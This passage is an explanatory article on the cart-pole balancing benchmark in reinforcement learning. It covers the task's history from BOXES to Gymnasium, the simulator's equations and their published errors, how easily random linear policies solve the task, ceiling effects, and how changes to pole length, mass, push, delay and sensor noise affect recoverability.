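# Cart-pole balancing as a test of reinforcement learning controllers under changed physics and attack

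## What is the cart-pole task, and how did it become a standard test?

The cart-pole task is a balancing problem from automatic control. A hinge without a motor joins an upright pole to a cart, which rolls left or right along a short straight track. A controller has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart so that the base stays under the pole's weight, much as a person balances a broom on an open palm. Engineers call the device the inverted pendulum, and teachers use it to demonstrate an unstable system. It also serves as a model of a rocket just after launch, when it is too slow for the air to steady it, according to a history of the device quoted in Green's *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task*.

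Reinforcement learning researchers adopted a simulated version of the cart-pole task decades ago because it could test learning methods with little computation. They now also use it to train a controller on one set of physical values, then lengthen the pole, weaken the push or falsify the sensor readings, and see how long the pole stays up. Interpreting these results requires some knowledge of the simulator, including what its variable `length` measures.

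### Reinforcement learning in cart-pole terms

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The *state* is everything about the system that affects what happens next. In cart-pole, it consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle from vertical and the rate at which that angle is changing. The *observation* is what the controller receives. It equals the state in the unmodified task, but an experimenter can make the two differ by tampering with the readings. An *action* is one push to the left or right. After each push, the simulator returns the next observation and a numerical *reward*.

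A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action; "controller" means the same thing here. An *episode* is one attempt at balancing, from the reset until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or time runs out. An episode's *return* is the sum of its rewards, and training is a search for a policy with a high return.

This vocabulary comes from the theory of Markov decision processes. Their defining property, according to Barto in *Reinforcement Learning*, is that the present state carries as much information about what comes next as the whole history would. Cart-pole has this property because the four numbers and the push together determine the next state, and the simulator adds no randomness after the start. If a controller saw only the position and the angle, its observations would lack this property, because they would not show whether a leaning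 pole was falling or on its way back up.

### The specification of CartPole-v1

The usual version of the task is CartPole-v1, from Gym, a library of practice environments that OpenAI released in 2016. *Cart Pole*, the maintained documentation from Gym's successor, Gymnasium, gives the following ranges.

| Observed number | Value at the start | Episode ends beyond | Bound of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
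| Cart position (m) | −0.05 to 0.05 | ±2.4 | ±4.8 |
| Cart velocity (m/s) | −0.05 to 0.05 | no limit | none |
| Pole angle (rad) | −0.05 to 0.05 | ±0.2095 (12°) | ±0.4189 (24°) |
| Pole angular velocity (rad/s) | −0.05 to 0.05 | no limit | none |

At each reset, the simulator draws all four start values independently and uniformly from the same narrow interval. The cart therefore starts within five centimetres of the middle of the track and the pole within about 2.9 degrees of vertical, both nearly at rest. Users can widen the interval at reset to make the task harder without changing the physics.

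The observation bounds in the last column of the table are twice the failure bounds. For the pole's angle, the observation bound is 24 degrees, but the episode ends once the pole leans past 12. According to a comment in Gym's source code, the programmers doubled the bounds so that the reading that ends an episode, which is by definition just outside the failure limit, would still be a legal observation.

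The controller has two actions, 0 for left and 1 for right, and both push the cart with the same fixed force. It must choose one at every step, so the pole never comes to rest. A successful policy switches sides often enough to keep the pole rocking slightly around the vertical.

Each step earns one point, including the step on which the pole falls, and an episode stops after 500 steps. The return is therefore the number of steps in the episode, at most 500. Each step simulates 0.02 seconds, so a perfect score means ten seconds of balance. The earlier version, v0, stopped after 200 steps, or four seconds. Gymnasium also registers a "reward threshold" for each version, 475 for v1 and 195 for v0, as a mark of good performance. An older edition of Gymnasium's page mistakenly gave the maximum returns, 500 and 200, as the thresholds. In papers that report cart-pole as "solved", the word may refer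 to either the threshold or the maximum.

Gymnasium ends an episode by *termination* if the pole tips too far or the cart moves too far from the center, and by *truncation* if the episode reaches the time limit with the pole still standing. An algorithm that treats truncation as failure during training will learn to expect no further reward from a well-balanced pole at step 500, even though the four observed numbers don't show which step it is. Gym's original interface did not separate the two cases, as noted in a code comment in relearn, a reinforcement learning library with its own cart-pole.

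### The equations of motion, and one step by hand

Six numbers define the task's default physics. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, a teaching page with a playable version, gives the same values for them as Gym's source code.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | gravity | 9.8 m/s² |
| *m*<sub>c</sub> | mass of the cart | 1.0 kg |
| *m* | mass of the pole | 0.1 kg |
| *l* | half-length: distance from the hinge to the pole's centre of mass | 0.5 m |
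| *F* | push | +10 N (right) or −10 N (left) |
| *τ* | time step | 0.02 s |

The code stores half the pole's length in a variable named `length`, which can mislead experimenters. The default value of 0.5 gives a one-metre pole, so setting `length` to 1.0 gives a two-metre pole.

Write *M* for the total mass of cart and pole (1.1 kg by default), *x* and *v* for the cart's position and velocity, *θ* for the pole's angle, positive to the right, and *ω* for its angular velocity. At every step the simulator computes an intermediate quantity *u*, then the pole's angular acceleration *α*, then the cart's acceleration *a*:

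```
u = (F + m l ω² sin θ) / M
α = (g sin θ − u cos θ) / ( l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M) )
a = u − m l α cos θ / M
```

The quantity *u* is roughly the acceleration that the push would give the cart and pole if they moved as one body, plus a small term for the pole's swinging. In the numerator of the second line, gravity tips the pole further in the direction it already leans, while accelerating the cart to the right tips the pole to the left. The denominator measures how strongly the pole resists turning. The 4/3 comes from treating the pole as a uniform rod that turns about its end, and the term after it is a small correction for the cart's movement in response to the swinging pole. The third line adds the pole's reaction on the cart.

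The simulator then moves time forward by Euler's method, the simplest way of turning accelerations into motion. It multiplies each rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the old value:

```
new x = x + τ v        new v = v + τ a
new θ = θ + τ ω        new ω = ω + τ α
```

In one example, the cart is at rest in the middle of the track, and the pole is motionless and leaning 0.05 radians to the right, the largest tilt at which an episode can start. The controller pushes right, so *F* = 10. Since *ω* is zero, *u* is 10/1.1 = 9.091. The sine of 0.05 is 0.04998 and its cosine is 0.99875, so the numerator of *α* is 0.490 − 9.080 = −8.590. The denominator is 0.5 × (1.3333 − 0.0907) = 0.6213. This gives *α* = −13.82 radians per second squared, where the minus sign means the pole starts to rotate back to the left, as expected. The cart's acceleration is 9.091 + 0.628 = 9.72 metres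 per second squared.

After one Euler step, the cart moves at 0.194 m/s and the pole turns at −0.276 rad/s. The cart's position and the pole's angle have not changed, because Euler's method updated them with the old velocities, which were zero. A push therefore changes the angle one step late. If the controller pushes right again, the angle drops to 0.0445 radians and the cart moves four millimetres.

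Gravity contributed only 0.490 to that numerator, against 9.080 from the push. The push dominates at small tilts, so it soon moves the pole too far. If the controller keeps pushing right, repeating the arithmetic shows that the pole passes through the vertical on the fifth step and leans more than 12 degrees to the left on the eleventh, which ends the episode with a return of 11. The same three lines determine how each of the six values affects the difficulty of the task.

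### From BOXES to Gymnasium

An engineer can design a controller directly from these equations, but the researchers who made cart-pole a test for learning systems wanted a program that could balance the pole without them.

In 1968, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described an early program that learned to balance the pole, in *BOXES: An Experiment in Adaptive Control*. The program split the range of each of the four state variables into a few intervals, giving a manageable number of boxes that covered all possible states. For each box, it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it came to favour the direction with the better record.

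Gym's version of the task comes from Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. They were interested in neural networks, and argued that a single unit inside a learning network faces a problem at least as hard as pole balancing. They set out to show that two neuron-like units could balance a pole. Their version was hard because the system received so little feedback. As Barto, Sutton and Watkins later described it in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, the only training information was a failure signal, which arrived when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of the track. The signal did not indicate which of the preceding pushes had been the mistake.

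The 1983 system dealt with this by dividing the work. One unit, the associative search element, held the policy and adjusted it. The other, the adaptive critic element, learned to predict how things would turn out from each state, and so supplied a running judgement long before any failure occurred. The critic's method belongs to a class that Sutton later named temporal-difference learning. In the slightly simplified form that Barto, Sutton and Watkins analyse, it starts from a discounted return,

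```
r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …        with 0 ≤ γ < 1
```

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and the discount factor *γ* makes distant ones count for less. Let *V*(*s*) be the critic's current estimate of this sum from state *s*. After one step, which brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the critic computes an error:

```
error = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)
```

The critic then adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. If the pole falls, the state just before the fall gets an unfavorable estimate. The next time the system enters that state, the unfavorable estimate passes back to the state before it, and so on, until the critic predicts danger many steps ahead. The critic learns from the system itself, so it does not need the equations of motion, whereas dynamic programming, the classical mathematics for such problems, requires a complete model of the system.

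When failure is the only signal, discounting is what makes a later fall better than an earlier one. Suppose that every step gives a reward of 0 and the fall gives −1. Without discounting, a policy that drops the pole after 20 steps and one that drops it after 400 both have a return of −1. With *γ* at 0.95, a fall ten steps away contributes −0.63 to the return and a fall a hundred steps away contributes −0.006. Gym's default reward of one point per step avoids this problem by counting survival directly. It is also more useful for robustness tests, because the return shows how long a policy lasted, not just that it failed. Gymnasium offers the original scheme as an option called `sutton_barto_reward`.

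Many later algorithms kept the split between a part that acts and a part that evaluates, a design now called actor–critic. Its inventors used that name in their retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor–Critic Architecture* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 2021). The cart-pole task spread along with the method. Sutton and his colleagues circulated a short C program for the simulation, and Gym's version is based on that program, according to the header of its source file.

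In 2016, Gym added a common interface. Every environment in the library accepts an action and returns an observation and a reward in the same way, so a researcher can run one learning program on cart-pole and dozens of other tasks without rewriting it. Gym also fixed cart-pole's constants, which made scores from different laboratories comparable. OpenAI later handed maintenance to an outside team, which now develops the library as Gymnasium. CartPole-v1 kept its name, and Gym's older documentation, *Cart Pole*, describes the same environment.

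### Errors in the published equations

Gym's simulator is based on the 1983 equations, which are often said to be wrong, so two generations of results may depend on incorrect mechanics.

Green points out a sign error in Barto, Sutton and Anderson, who list gravity as −9.8 although their formula needs a positive number. In a simulation using the printed values, gravity would pull the pole upright, so no controller would be needed. Green could not tell whether the original experiments contained the error. Gym's code uses +9.8.

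Green also wants to replace the 4/3 in the formula for *α* with 7/3, but this objection looks mistaken. A uniform rod of mass *m* and half-length *l* has a moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) of *ml*²/3 about its centre. Moving the axis to the hinge adds *ml*², for a total of 4/3 *ml*². Green's derivation counts *ml*² twice by adding it to a figure that is already for the hinge. Campbell also arrives at 4/3, using Hamilton's principle, a general method of mechanics. Without friction, Campbell's equations rearrange into exactly those in Gym.

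The best-known correction concerns friction. Florian (2007), in *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, derives the motion afresh, with friction both at the hinge and between cart and track. The 1983 paper gave the track friction a constant size. Real sliding friction grows with the force that presses the cart onto the track, and that force varies as the pole swings:

```
N = M g − m l (α sin θ + ω² cos θ)
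```

Putting this into the equations gives a longer formula for *α*, which relearn implements:

```
    g sin θ + cos θ [ μ g − (F + m l ω² (sin θ + μ cos θ)) / M ] − μₚ ω / (m l)
α = ---------------------------------------------------------------------------
                 l ( 4/3 − (m cos θ / M) (cos θ − μ) )
```

Here *μ*ₚ is the friction coefficient of the hinge, and *μ* is that of the track. The sign of *μ* depends on the direction of *N* and of the cart's motion. The calculation is slightly circular, since *α* depends on the sign of *N* and *N* depends on *α*. The library therefore assumes that the sign of *N* has not changed since the previous step, and recomputes if it has.

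When both friction coefficients are zero, Florian's formula and the older one are identical, and both match Gym's second line. The track and hinge in CartPole-v1 have no friction, so the error does not affect it. Gym's programmers evidently knew of Florian's report, because a comment beside the equations refers readers to it.

The correction does matter to anyone who adds friction as a changed condition or uses a simulator that already includes it. Relearn takes its other constants from Gym's CartPole-v1 but sets both friction coefficients to 0.01 by default. The cart and pole together weigh about 10.8 newtons, so the drag is roughly 0.11 newtons, compared with a push of 10 newtons. The effect is small, but it means that Relearn and Gym simulate slightly different physics.

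Gym shares a separate approximation, Euler's method, with the 1983 paper. Barto, Sutton and Anderson first used a more accurate method of integration, then switched to Euler steps of 0.02 seconds to save computing time, after seeing no discrepancy they thought significant. Green tested the approximation on a pole that starts out horizontal and swings freely for 15 seconds. To keep the final angle within 0.01 radians of the correct value, Euler's method needed steps of 0.0001 seconds, while a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which samples the motion several times within each step, could use steps of a sixth of a second. With Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, half the size of Gym's, the simulated pendulum visibly gained energy that nothing had supplied.

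That is a harsher test than balancing, where errors have less opportunity to build up because the pole stays within 12 degrees and the controller pushes the cart every 0.02 seconds. The approximation also does not favour one policy over another inside the simulator, since the same arithmetic applies to all of them. But it makes the time step an unusual physical parameter, because changing it alters both how often the controller acts and how accurately the simulator computes the pole's fall.

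## How hard is cart-pole, and why use so simple a problem?

Cart-pole is very easy. A rule with four numbers can balance the pole, and researchers who picked the numbers at random found working rules within a few dozen tries. Success on the task is therefore weak evidence that a learning algorithm is good. This matters less in a robustness test, where the informative score comes from the changed environment, but it still limits what the test can show.

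### Reasons for using the task

Researchers use cart-pole mainly because simulating it takes little computing time. Most learning algorithms start from random weights, so the same algorithm produces a different policy each time. An experimenter therefore trains several policies with different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and tests each one on every variant of the physics, over many episodes because the starting positions vary. Ten seeds, twenty variants and a hundred episodes for each pairing come to 20,000 episodes. On a real cart, these would take up to 55 hours of balancing, plus the time to reset the pole after each attempt.

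Cart-pole is fast to simulate. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) ran 200,000 episodes in about 190 seconds on a 32-core machine. Their episodes were short because most of the controllers dropped the pole early. But even if full-length episodes took twenty times as long, the 20,000 test episodes would take less than seven minutes on the same machine. Running 200,000 episodes of Acrobot, a small Gym task with a two-link pendulum, took them about four hours.

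Failures are also easy to diagnose. The state has only four numbers, each with a physical meaning, so an experimenter can print the last fifty steps before a failure and see whether the cart ran out of track or the pole tipped too far. Since the equations of motion are known, the experimenter can also tell a policy's mistake from a situation that no policy could have survived, by calculating whether any sequence of pushes could still have prevented the failure.

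Classical control theory provides a reference for the same reason. If a controller designed from the equations can balance a longer pole and a trained network can't, the failure comes from the network, not the physics. Hein, Limmer and Runkler's *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* compares two classical design methods with six learning methods on the nominal task, using the same batch of recorded data for all of them. Three of the learning methods produced policies that a person can read, as short equations or compact sets of fuzzy rules.

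### A linear policy is enough

A linear policy multiplies each observation by a fixed weight, adds the results and looks at the sign of the sum:

```
push right if   w₁ x + w₂ v + w₃ θ + w₄ ω > 0
push left otherwise
```

The symbols mean the same as in the equations of motion. In *The Pole Balancing Problem*, Brownlee (2005) gives this rule as a solution to the task and points out that a single artificial neuron can implement it. Widrow and Smith trained such a neuron to copy a linear controller in 1964, four years before BOXES.

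The rule works because the physics is itself almost linear while the pole is nearly upright. Up to the failure limit of 12 degrees, the sine of the angle differs from the angle by less than one per cent. With the default values, the formula for the pole's angular acceleration then shrinks to roughly

```
α ≈ 15.8 θ − 1.46 F
```

At 12 degrees, the largest angle the task allows, gravity accelerates the pole by about 3.3 radians per second squared and the push by about 14.6. The push can therefore overcome gravity at any allowed angle, so the controller only has to time its changes of direction.

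A controller that used only the angle, always pushing towards the side of the lean, would bring the pole back to vertical at speed and send it over to the other side. The weight on angular velocity makes the controller reverse its push before the pole reaches vertical. If the cart's position and velocity are ignored, the weighted sum changes sign where *ω* = −(*w*₃/*w*₄) *θ*. The controller keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity close to this line by switching between left and right pushes. On the line, the pole's speed falls in proportion to its tilt, so the tilt decays exponentially.

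With weights on only the angle and angular velocity, the pole would stay up but the cart could drift off the track. The weights on the cart's position and velocity prevent this. They have to be positive like the other two. When the cart is right of centre, the positive position weight makes the controller push it further right at first, which tips the pole to the left. The controller then has to drive the cart left to stay under the pole.

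Brownlee notes that the linear rule fails when the cart is far enough from the centre. The formula suggests that this happens because the controller steers towards a lean that grows with the cart's distance from the centre. When both velocities are near zero, that lean is *θ* = −(*w*₁/*w*₃) *x*, where the sum is zero. If *w*₁ is a tenth of *w*₃, the lean for a cart 2.1 metres out is 12 degrees, which ends the episode.

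### Guessing the weights

Multiplying all four weights by the same positive number does not change the sign of the sum, so only their ratios matter. That leaves three numbers to get roughly right, and finding them does not require a learning algorithm.

Geva and Sitte (1993), in *A cartpole experiment benchmark for trainable controllers*, made this point against the neural network research of their time. They showed that a random search could quickly find weights for controllers that worked over a wide range of starting conditions. They argued that finding a satisfactory neural controller was therefore not enough to prove a training method effective. Because these controllers worked from such a wide range of starting conditions, the task is not easy merely because episodes start near vertical.

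To measure how easy cart-pole is, Oller and colleagues drew every weight of a network from a standard normal distribution, ran the untrained network for 20 episodes, and recorded its average score. They repeated this for 10,000 networks of each of three designs: a linear one with 8 weights, one with a hidden layer of four units (24 weights), and one with two such layers (40 weights). The linear design has 8 weights because it computes a separate sum for each push and chooses the push with the larger sum, which is equivalent to the four-weight rule above.

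On CartPole-v0, where the maximum score is 200, over 3 per cent of the random linear networks averaged above the "solved" threshold of 195. At that rate, it takes about 33 random guesses on average to find such a network, and 100 guesses have about a 95 per cent chance of including one. Oller and colleagues called the task trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

Their results on Gym's other small control tasks show that this is not true of every toy problem. The table gives the best average score among the 10,000 networks of each kind. Higher scores are better on every task.

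| Task | "Solved" score | Best linear network | Best network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Acrobot-v1 | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| MountainCar-v0 | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | 90 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Pendulum-v0 | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |

Cart-pole was the only task of the five on which a random linear network reached the threshold.

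A programmer found much the same in an informal experiment, drawing four weights uniformly between −1 and 1, running a single episode, and drawing again until a policy lasted 200 steps. Over 1,000 repetitions this took 13.53 episodes on average, or a success rate of about 7 per cent per guess. The rate is probably higher than 3 per cent mainly because one lucky episode was enough. Oller and colleagues found many networks with middling average scores that balanced the pole from some starting positions and dropped it from others. Guessing was also much faster than a policy gradient method the programmer tried, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that gradually shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected.

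*The Difficulty of Cartpole* describes a similar trial with 2,000 untrained networks, each with four hidden units. Fifty of them played a perfect game. When pushes were chosen by coin flip instead, most episodes lasted 10 to 30 steps, and the longest of 2,000 lasted 104. An untrained network differs from random pushing because it applies one fixed rule throughout the episode, and a fair number of such rules happen to balance the pole.

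A trained cart-pole policy may still be good, but a score of 500 in the nominal environment is very weak evidence for the algorithm that produced it. The problem may extend beyond cart-pole, since *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports competitive results on larger simulated robots using a search that improves linear policies by random trials.

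### The ceiling effect

A perfect score also hides differences between policies. Suppose one policy keeps the pole within a degree of vertical, while another lets it swing out to 11 degrees on each side before turning it back. Both last 500 steps and score 500, although the second comes within a degree of failure on every swing.

A change in the physics exposes a difference between the two policies that their nominal scores don't show. Under a full opposing push of 10 newtons, the second policy's pole stops at 11 degrees if it passes 8 degrees at about 1.12 radians per second, according to the approximate formula above. If the push drops to 7 newtons, a pole passing 8 degrees at the same speed wouldn't stop until nearly 13 degrees, so it crosses the limit and the episode ends. The first policy's pole has 11 degrees to spare before the limit.

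This loss of information at the top of the scale is a ceiling effect. *The Difficulty of Cartpole* gives an example in which a 200-step limit groups networks that could have lasted 250 steps with networks that could have lasted 1,000. A step limit can also hide a slow drift of the cart. A cart that starts in the middle and drifts at 0.2 metres per second has moved two metres by step 500, so the policy gets a full score two seconds before the cart would have left the track.

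Raising the limit would expose the drift, but it would not expose the wide swings if they never grow. According to Brownlee, Geva and Sitte suggested going beyond survival time to measure how long the controller takes to steady the system, how much it oscillates, how far the cart is from the centre, and the pole's angle over time. Randall, Thorne and Wild, in *Standard comparison of adaptive controllers to solve the cart pole problem*, also scored controllers on more than balancing time. They complained that researchers used different versions of the system and rarely compared their results.

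Pasemann, in *Evolving Neurocontrollers for Balancing an Inverted Pendulum*, used a stricter test. A controller had to balance the pole, avoid the ends of the track and bring the cart back to the centre, from a grid of starting positions and angles. His evolutionary algorithm, which varies a population of networks and keeps the better ones, found a single-neuron controller that met all three demands when it received the full state. When he withheld the two velocities, the simplest controller he found fed its own output back into itself. It kept the pole up and the cart off the ends from a wide range of starts, but the cart oscillated around the centre indefinitely. Gym's reward would give the two controllers the same score from any start that both survived.

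### When the changed environment is the real test

People who use cart-pole for robustness research reasonably reply that the nominal score only confirms that training worked. The test begins when they lengthen the pole or falsify the readings. On this view, an easy starting task even helps, because if every policy scores 500 before the change, then as far as the score can show, a difference afterwards can't come from one policy having learned the original task better.

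The reply holds only if the change spreads the scores out. If all the policies still reach 500, the ceiling effect remains in the new environment. If they all fail within ten steps, the scores are just as uninformative, and it may be that no controller could have done better. The classical reference is useful here because if a well-designed controller can balance the pole in a variant, the task is at least possible.

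Repeating the random guessing in the changed environment also helps. If 3 per cent of random linear policies survive there too, the variant is about as easy to solve as the original, and a policy trained directly on it has achieved little by surviving. Survival is more informative for a policy trained only on the nominal values, because it had no chance to adapt to the change, though a random linear policy may be just as robust.

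Claims about training algorithms need more care than claims about single policies. Gym gives the same reward whether the pole leans 1 degree or 11, so once a policy reliably reaches 500 steps, reducing the swing further doesn't raise its score. The policy's remaining margin for error may then depend on its random starting weights or on when the experimenter stopped training. An algorithm can look robust because one run happened to produce a steady policy, and only repeated runs with different seeds can rule that out. Repeating runs can be laborious even on this small problem. In *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment* (1993), Geva and Sitte compared the 1983 actor–critic system with the best proportional–derivative controllers, which set the push from the size of an error and its rate of change. They found that the system's learning was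 apparently chaotic, which made its performance very slow to assess on the computers of the time.

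## Which physical changes make balancing harder, and when is it impossible?

A change to the physics can make the pole fall faster, leaving the controller less time to react. It can also weaken the push relative to the weight it has to move. Two formulas derived from the equations of motion measure these effects. According to them, shortening the pole has only the first effect, and weakening the push has only the second.

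### How fast the pole falls

The previous section simplified the formula for the pole's angular acceleration near vertical and filled in the default values. With the symbols left in, and *M* again the total mass of cart and pole, it reads

```
α = (g θ − F/M) / ( l (4/3 − m/M) )
```

Collecting the constants into one number, *λ*, gives

```
λ = sqrt( g / ( l (4/3 − m/M) ) )
α = λ² ( θ − F/(M g) )
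```

This *λ* is the growth rate. With no push, the tilt's acceleration is *λ*² times the tilt, so the tilt is the sum of a growing exponential, e^(*λt*), and a shrinking one, e^(−*λt*). The growing one soon dominates. With the default values, *λ*² is 9.8 / (0.5 × 1.2424) = 15.78, so *λ* is 3.97 per second, and an uncorrected tilt eventually doubles about every 0.17 seconds, or roughly every nine steps.

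A pole on real equipment can fall faster. Campbell, Crawford and Morris, in *Friction and the Inverted Pendulum Stabilization Problem*, list the masses and dimensions of a laboratory cart whose pole has a half-length of 0.305 metres. Without friction, these values give a growth rate of 5.3 per second.

### How far the pole can lean before it is lost

Whether a push can still save the pole depends on both its tilt and its speed. A pole that leans a long way but is already swinging back may need no help, while an upright pole that is tipping fast may be beyond saving. The useful quantity is a combination of the two:

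```
z = θ + ω/λ
```

The tilt changes at the rate *ω* and the tilting speed at the rate *α*, so *z* changes at the rate *ω* + *α*/*λ*. Substituting the formula for *α* gives

```
rate of change of z = λ ( z − F/(M g) )
```

Suppose *z* is positive, meaning that the pole is on course to fall to the right. The best response is a full push to the right. If *z* is smaller than *F*/(*Mg*), the bracket is negative and *z* shrinks. If it is larger, *z* keeps growing whatever the controller does. The same holds on the left with the signs reversed, so the recoverable region is

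```
| θ + ω/λ | < F/(M g)
```

where *F* now means the size of the push. For a motionless pole, the edge of the region is the tilt at which a full push exactly balances gravity. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018) calls this edge the "point of no return" for a pendulum with a limited motor.

With the default push of 10 newtons, the edge in the linear formula is at 10 / (1.1 × 9.8) = 0.93 radians, or 53 degrees, but the formula is inaccurate at such a large tilt. In the full equations, a motionless pole balances where tan *θ* = *F*/(*Mg*), which is at 43 degrees. Both angles are far beyond the 12 degrees at which an episode ends.

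On a plot of tilt against speed, the region of recoverable states is an endless diagonal strip, because the pole can recover from any tilt if it is swinging back at the right speed. *Finding Control Invariant Sets via Lipschitz Constants of Linear Programs* (2024) describes the same feature in a pendulum with limited torque at its hinge, and adds a speed limit to keep the region finite.

A simple policy can recover the pole from anywhere in the strip by pushing right when *z* is positive and left when *z* is negative. This is the linear policy of the previous section with weights only on angle and angular velocity, in the ratio *λ* to 1. *Ball on a beam* (2010) reports a similar result for a ball balanced on a tilting beam, where a linear controller whose output is capped at the motor's limit can recover from nearly every recoverable state if its weights are large enough. The best ratio depends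 on the pole's length, so a policy tuned to one length recovers from less of the strip at another, though it may still balance a pole that starts near vertical.

The region does not account for the limited length of the track. To hold a pole at a steady lean of 0.05 radians, the cart has to accelerate at 0.49 metres per second squared, and from the centre it would reach the end of the track in about 3.1 seconds. To slow the cart, the controller must first tip the pole the other way. The controller cannot recover from a state outside the region, and it may run out of track before it recovers from a state inside it.

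### Seven versions of the physics

The table gives the formulas' results for the default values and for six changes, each made separately. The third column shows how much one 0.02-second push changes the pole's tilting speed.

| Change | Growth rate *λ* (1/s) | Effect of one push on *ω* (rad/s) | Edge of recoverable region (rad) | The same in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 53 |
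| Half-length 0.25 m | 5.62 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 53 |
| Half-length 1.0 m | 2.81 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 53 |
| Gravity 19.6 m/s² | 5.62 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 27 |
| Pole mass 1 kg | 4.85 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 29 |
| Cart mass 5 kg | 3.86 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Push 2 N | 3.97 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 11 |

The pole's length affects how fast a tilt grows but not the edge of the recoverable region. Gravity's turning effect on the pole grows with its length, but the pole's resistance to turning grows with the square of its length, so a shorter pole accelerates faster from the same tilt. Shortening the pole increases the effect of the push in the same proportion, so the edge stays where it is. Doubling gravity speeds up the fall exactly as much as halving the pole's length, but it also halves the recoverable region because it doesn't increase the effect of the push.

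A heavier pole falls faster because it pushes the cart out from under itself as it tips. This effect is limited because the term *m*/*M* can only range from 0 to 1, so even a pole that vastly outweighed the cart would fall with no more than twice the growth rate of a very light one. A heavy pole makes balancing harder mainly because the same push has to move more weight.

A 5-kilogram cart and a 2-newton push change the task in almost the same way, although an experimenter would set them through different variables. In both variants, the edge of the recoverable region lies just inside the 12-degree failure limit, so a pole can be impossible to recover while the episode continues. With a 2-newton push, for example, a motionless pole at 11 degrees cannot be recovered, but it takes more than 20 steps to reach 12 degrees, and each step still earns a point.

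### A failed policy or an impossible variant

The pole can be balanced in all seven versions. At the start of an episode, the tilt and the tilting speed are each at most 0.05, so *z* is at most 0.05 + 0.05/*λ*. For the slowest pole in the table this is 0.068, which is well inside even the narrowest region, which extends to 0.19. By a rough estimate, recovering from the worst start with a 2-newton push takes less than a metre of track. A policy that drops the pole in any of these versions has therefore failed at a task that another policy could have done.

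The 2-newton version, however, leaves little room for error. The policy from the previous section that lets the pole swing out to 11 degrees could not bring it back from that angle with only 2 newtons.

The task becomes impossible from some starting positions when the push drops below about 0.67 newtons, or when the total mass rises above about 16 kilograms with the default push. At 0.3 newtons, about 44 per cent of episodes start where recovery is impossible, so no policy could keep the pole up for 500 steps in more than about 56 per cent of all episodes. Anyone comparing policies at that setting would need to judge them against this lower maximum.

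The same calculation helps with a single failed episode. An experimenter can compute *z* at every step and find the first step at which it left the region. The decisive mistake came before that step. On the default physics, the 12-degree rule usually ends the episode long before *z* gets that far, so the test has to include the rule. Let *b* stand for *F*/(*Mg*) and *θ*<sub>max</sub> for the failure angle. If the pole is tipping outwards and *b* is larger than *θ*<sub>max</sub>, a full push stops it in time only if

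```
(ω/λ)² < (b − θ)² − (b − θmax)²
```

An upright pole on the default cart passes this test if it is tipping at less than about 2.3 radians per second. Without the 12-degree rule, the limit would be 3.7 radians per second.

Each controller also has a region of attraction, the set of states from which it recovers. On the same simulated cart-pole, *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2022) estimated different regions for a controller that received the true state and one that worked from camera images. A controller's region of attraction can't be larger than the recoverable region, but it can be much smaller. For example, a controller designed as if its push had no limit may command a force that the motor can't supply. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) discusses a safety condition for a pendulum that is valid when the push is unlimited, and identifies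 the limit on the push as the main difficulty in applying the condition.

### Why delay makes short poles harder

A short pole is harder to save from a given tilt than a long one, as anyone who has tried to balance a pencil on a fingertip knows. Delay causes this difference, even if the edge of the recoverable region is the same for both poles.

When a controller acts on a reading *d* seconds old, the pole has moved since that reading. If the controller's pushes cancel out during the delay, *z* grows by a factor of e^(*λd*). The tilt of a pole that starts at rest grows more slowly at first, because the pole has to pick up speed, and approaches this exponential growth later. The table shows the factor for delays of one simulator step, 0.1 seconds, and 0.3 seconds.

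| Half-length | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.12 | 1.75 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 m | 1.08 | 1.49 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 m | 1.06 | 1.32 | 2.3 |

A delay of one step is nearly harmless at any of these lengths. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the shortest pole has moved more than twice as far out of position as the longest by the time the controller responds. In real carts, sensors, computation and motors all cause delays.

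Delay also shrinks the set of starts that a controller can handle, because *z* must still be inside the region when the first push based on an observation arrives. With a 2-newton push and a 0.3-second delay, the largest starting value of *z* grows from 0.063 to 0.21 before that push arrives. The region ends at 0.19, so no controller could save every start. Neither the weak push nor the delay rules out any start on its own, so testing each change alone would miss this.

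### The least possible amplification of noise

Sensor noise makes balancing harder even when the push is strong enough. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) derived a lower limit on how strongly any controller amplifies this noise. They model a person balancing a stick on a hand, with the hand as the cart and the eyes as the sensor. They treat the stick as a weight at the end of a massless rod and give a conversion for ordinary sticks, after which the growth rate in their model is exactly *λ*.

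They consider a steady, oscillating error in the reading of the stick's position, and ask how far it moves the real stick. The answer depends on the frequency of the error, so they take the worst one. If the person watches a point high enough on the stick, then

```
worst-case amplification ≥ e^(λ d)
```

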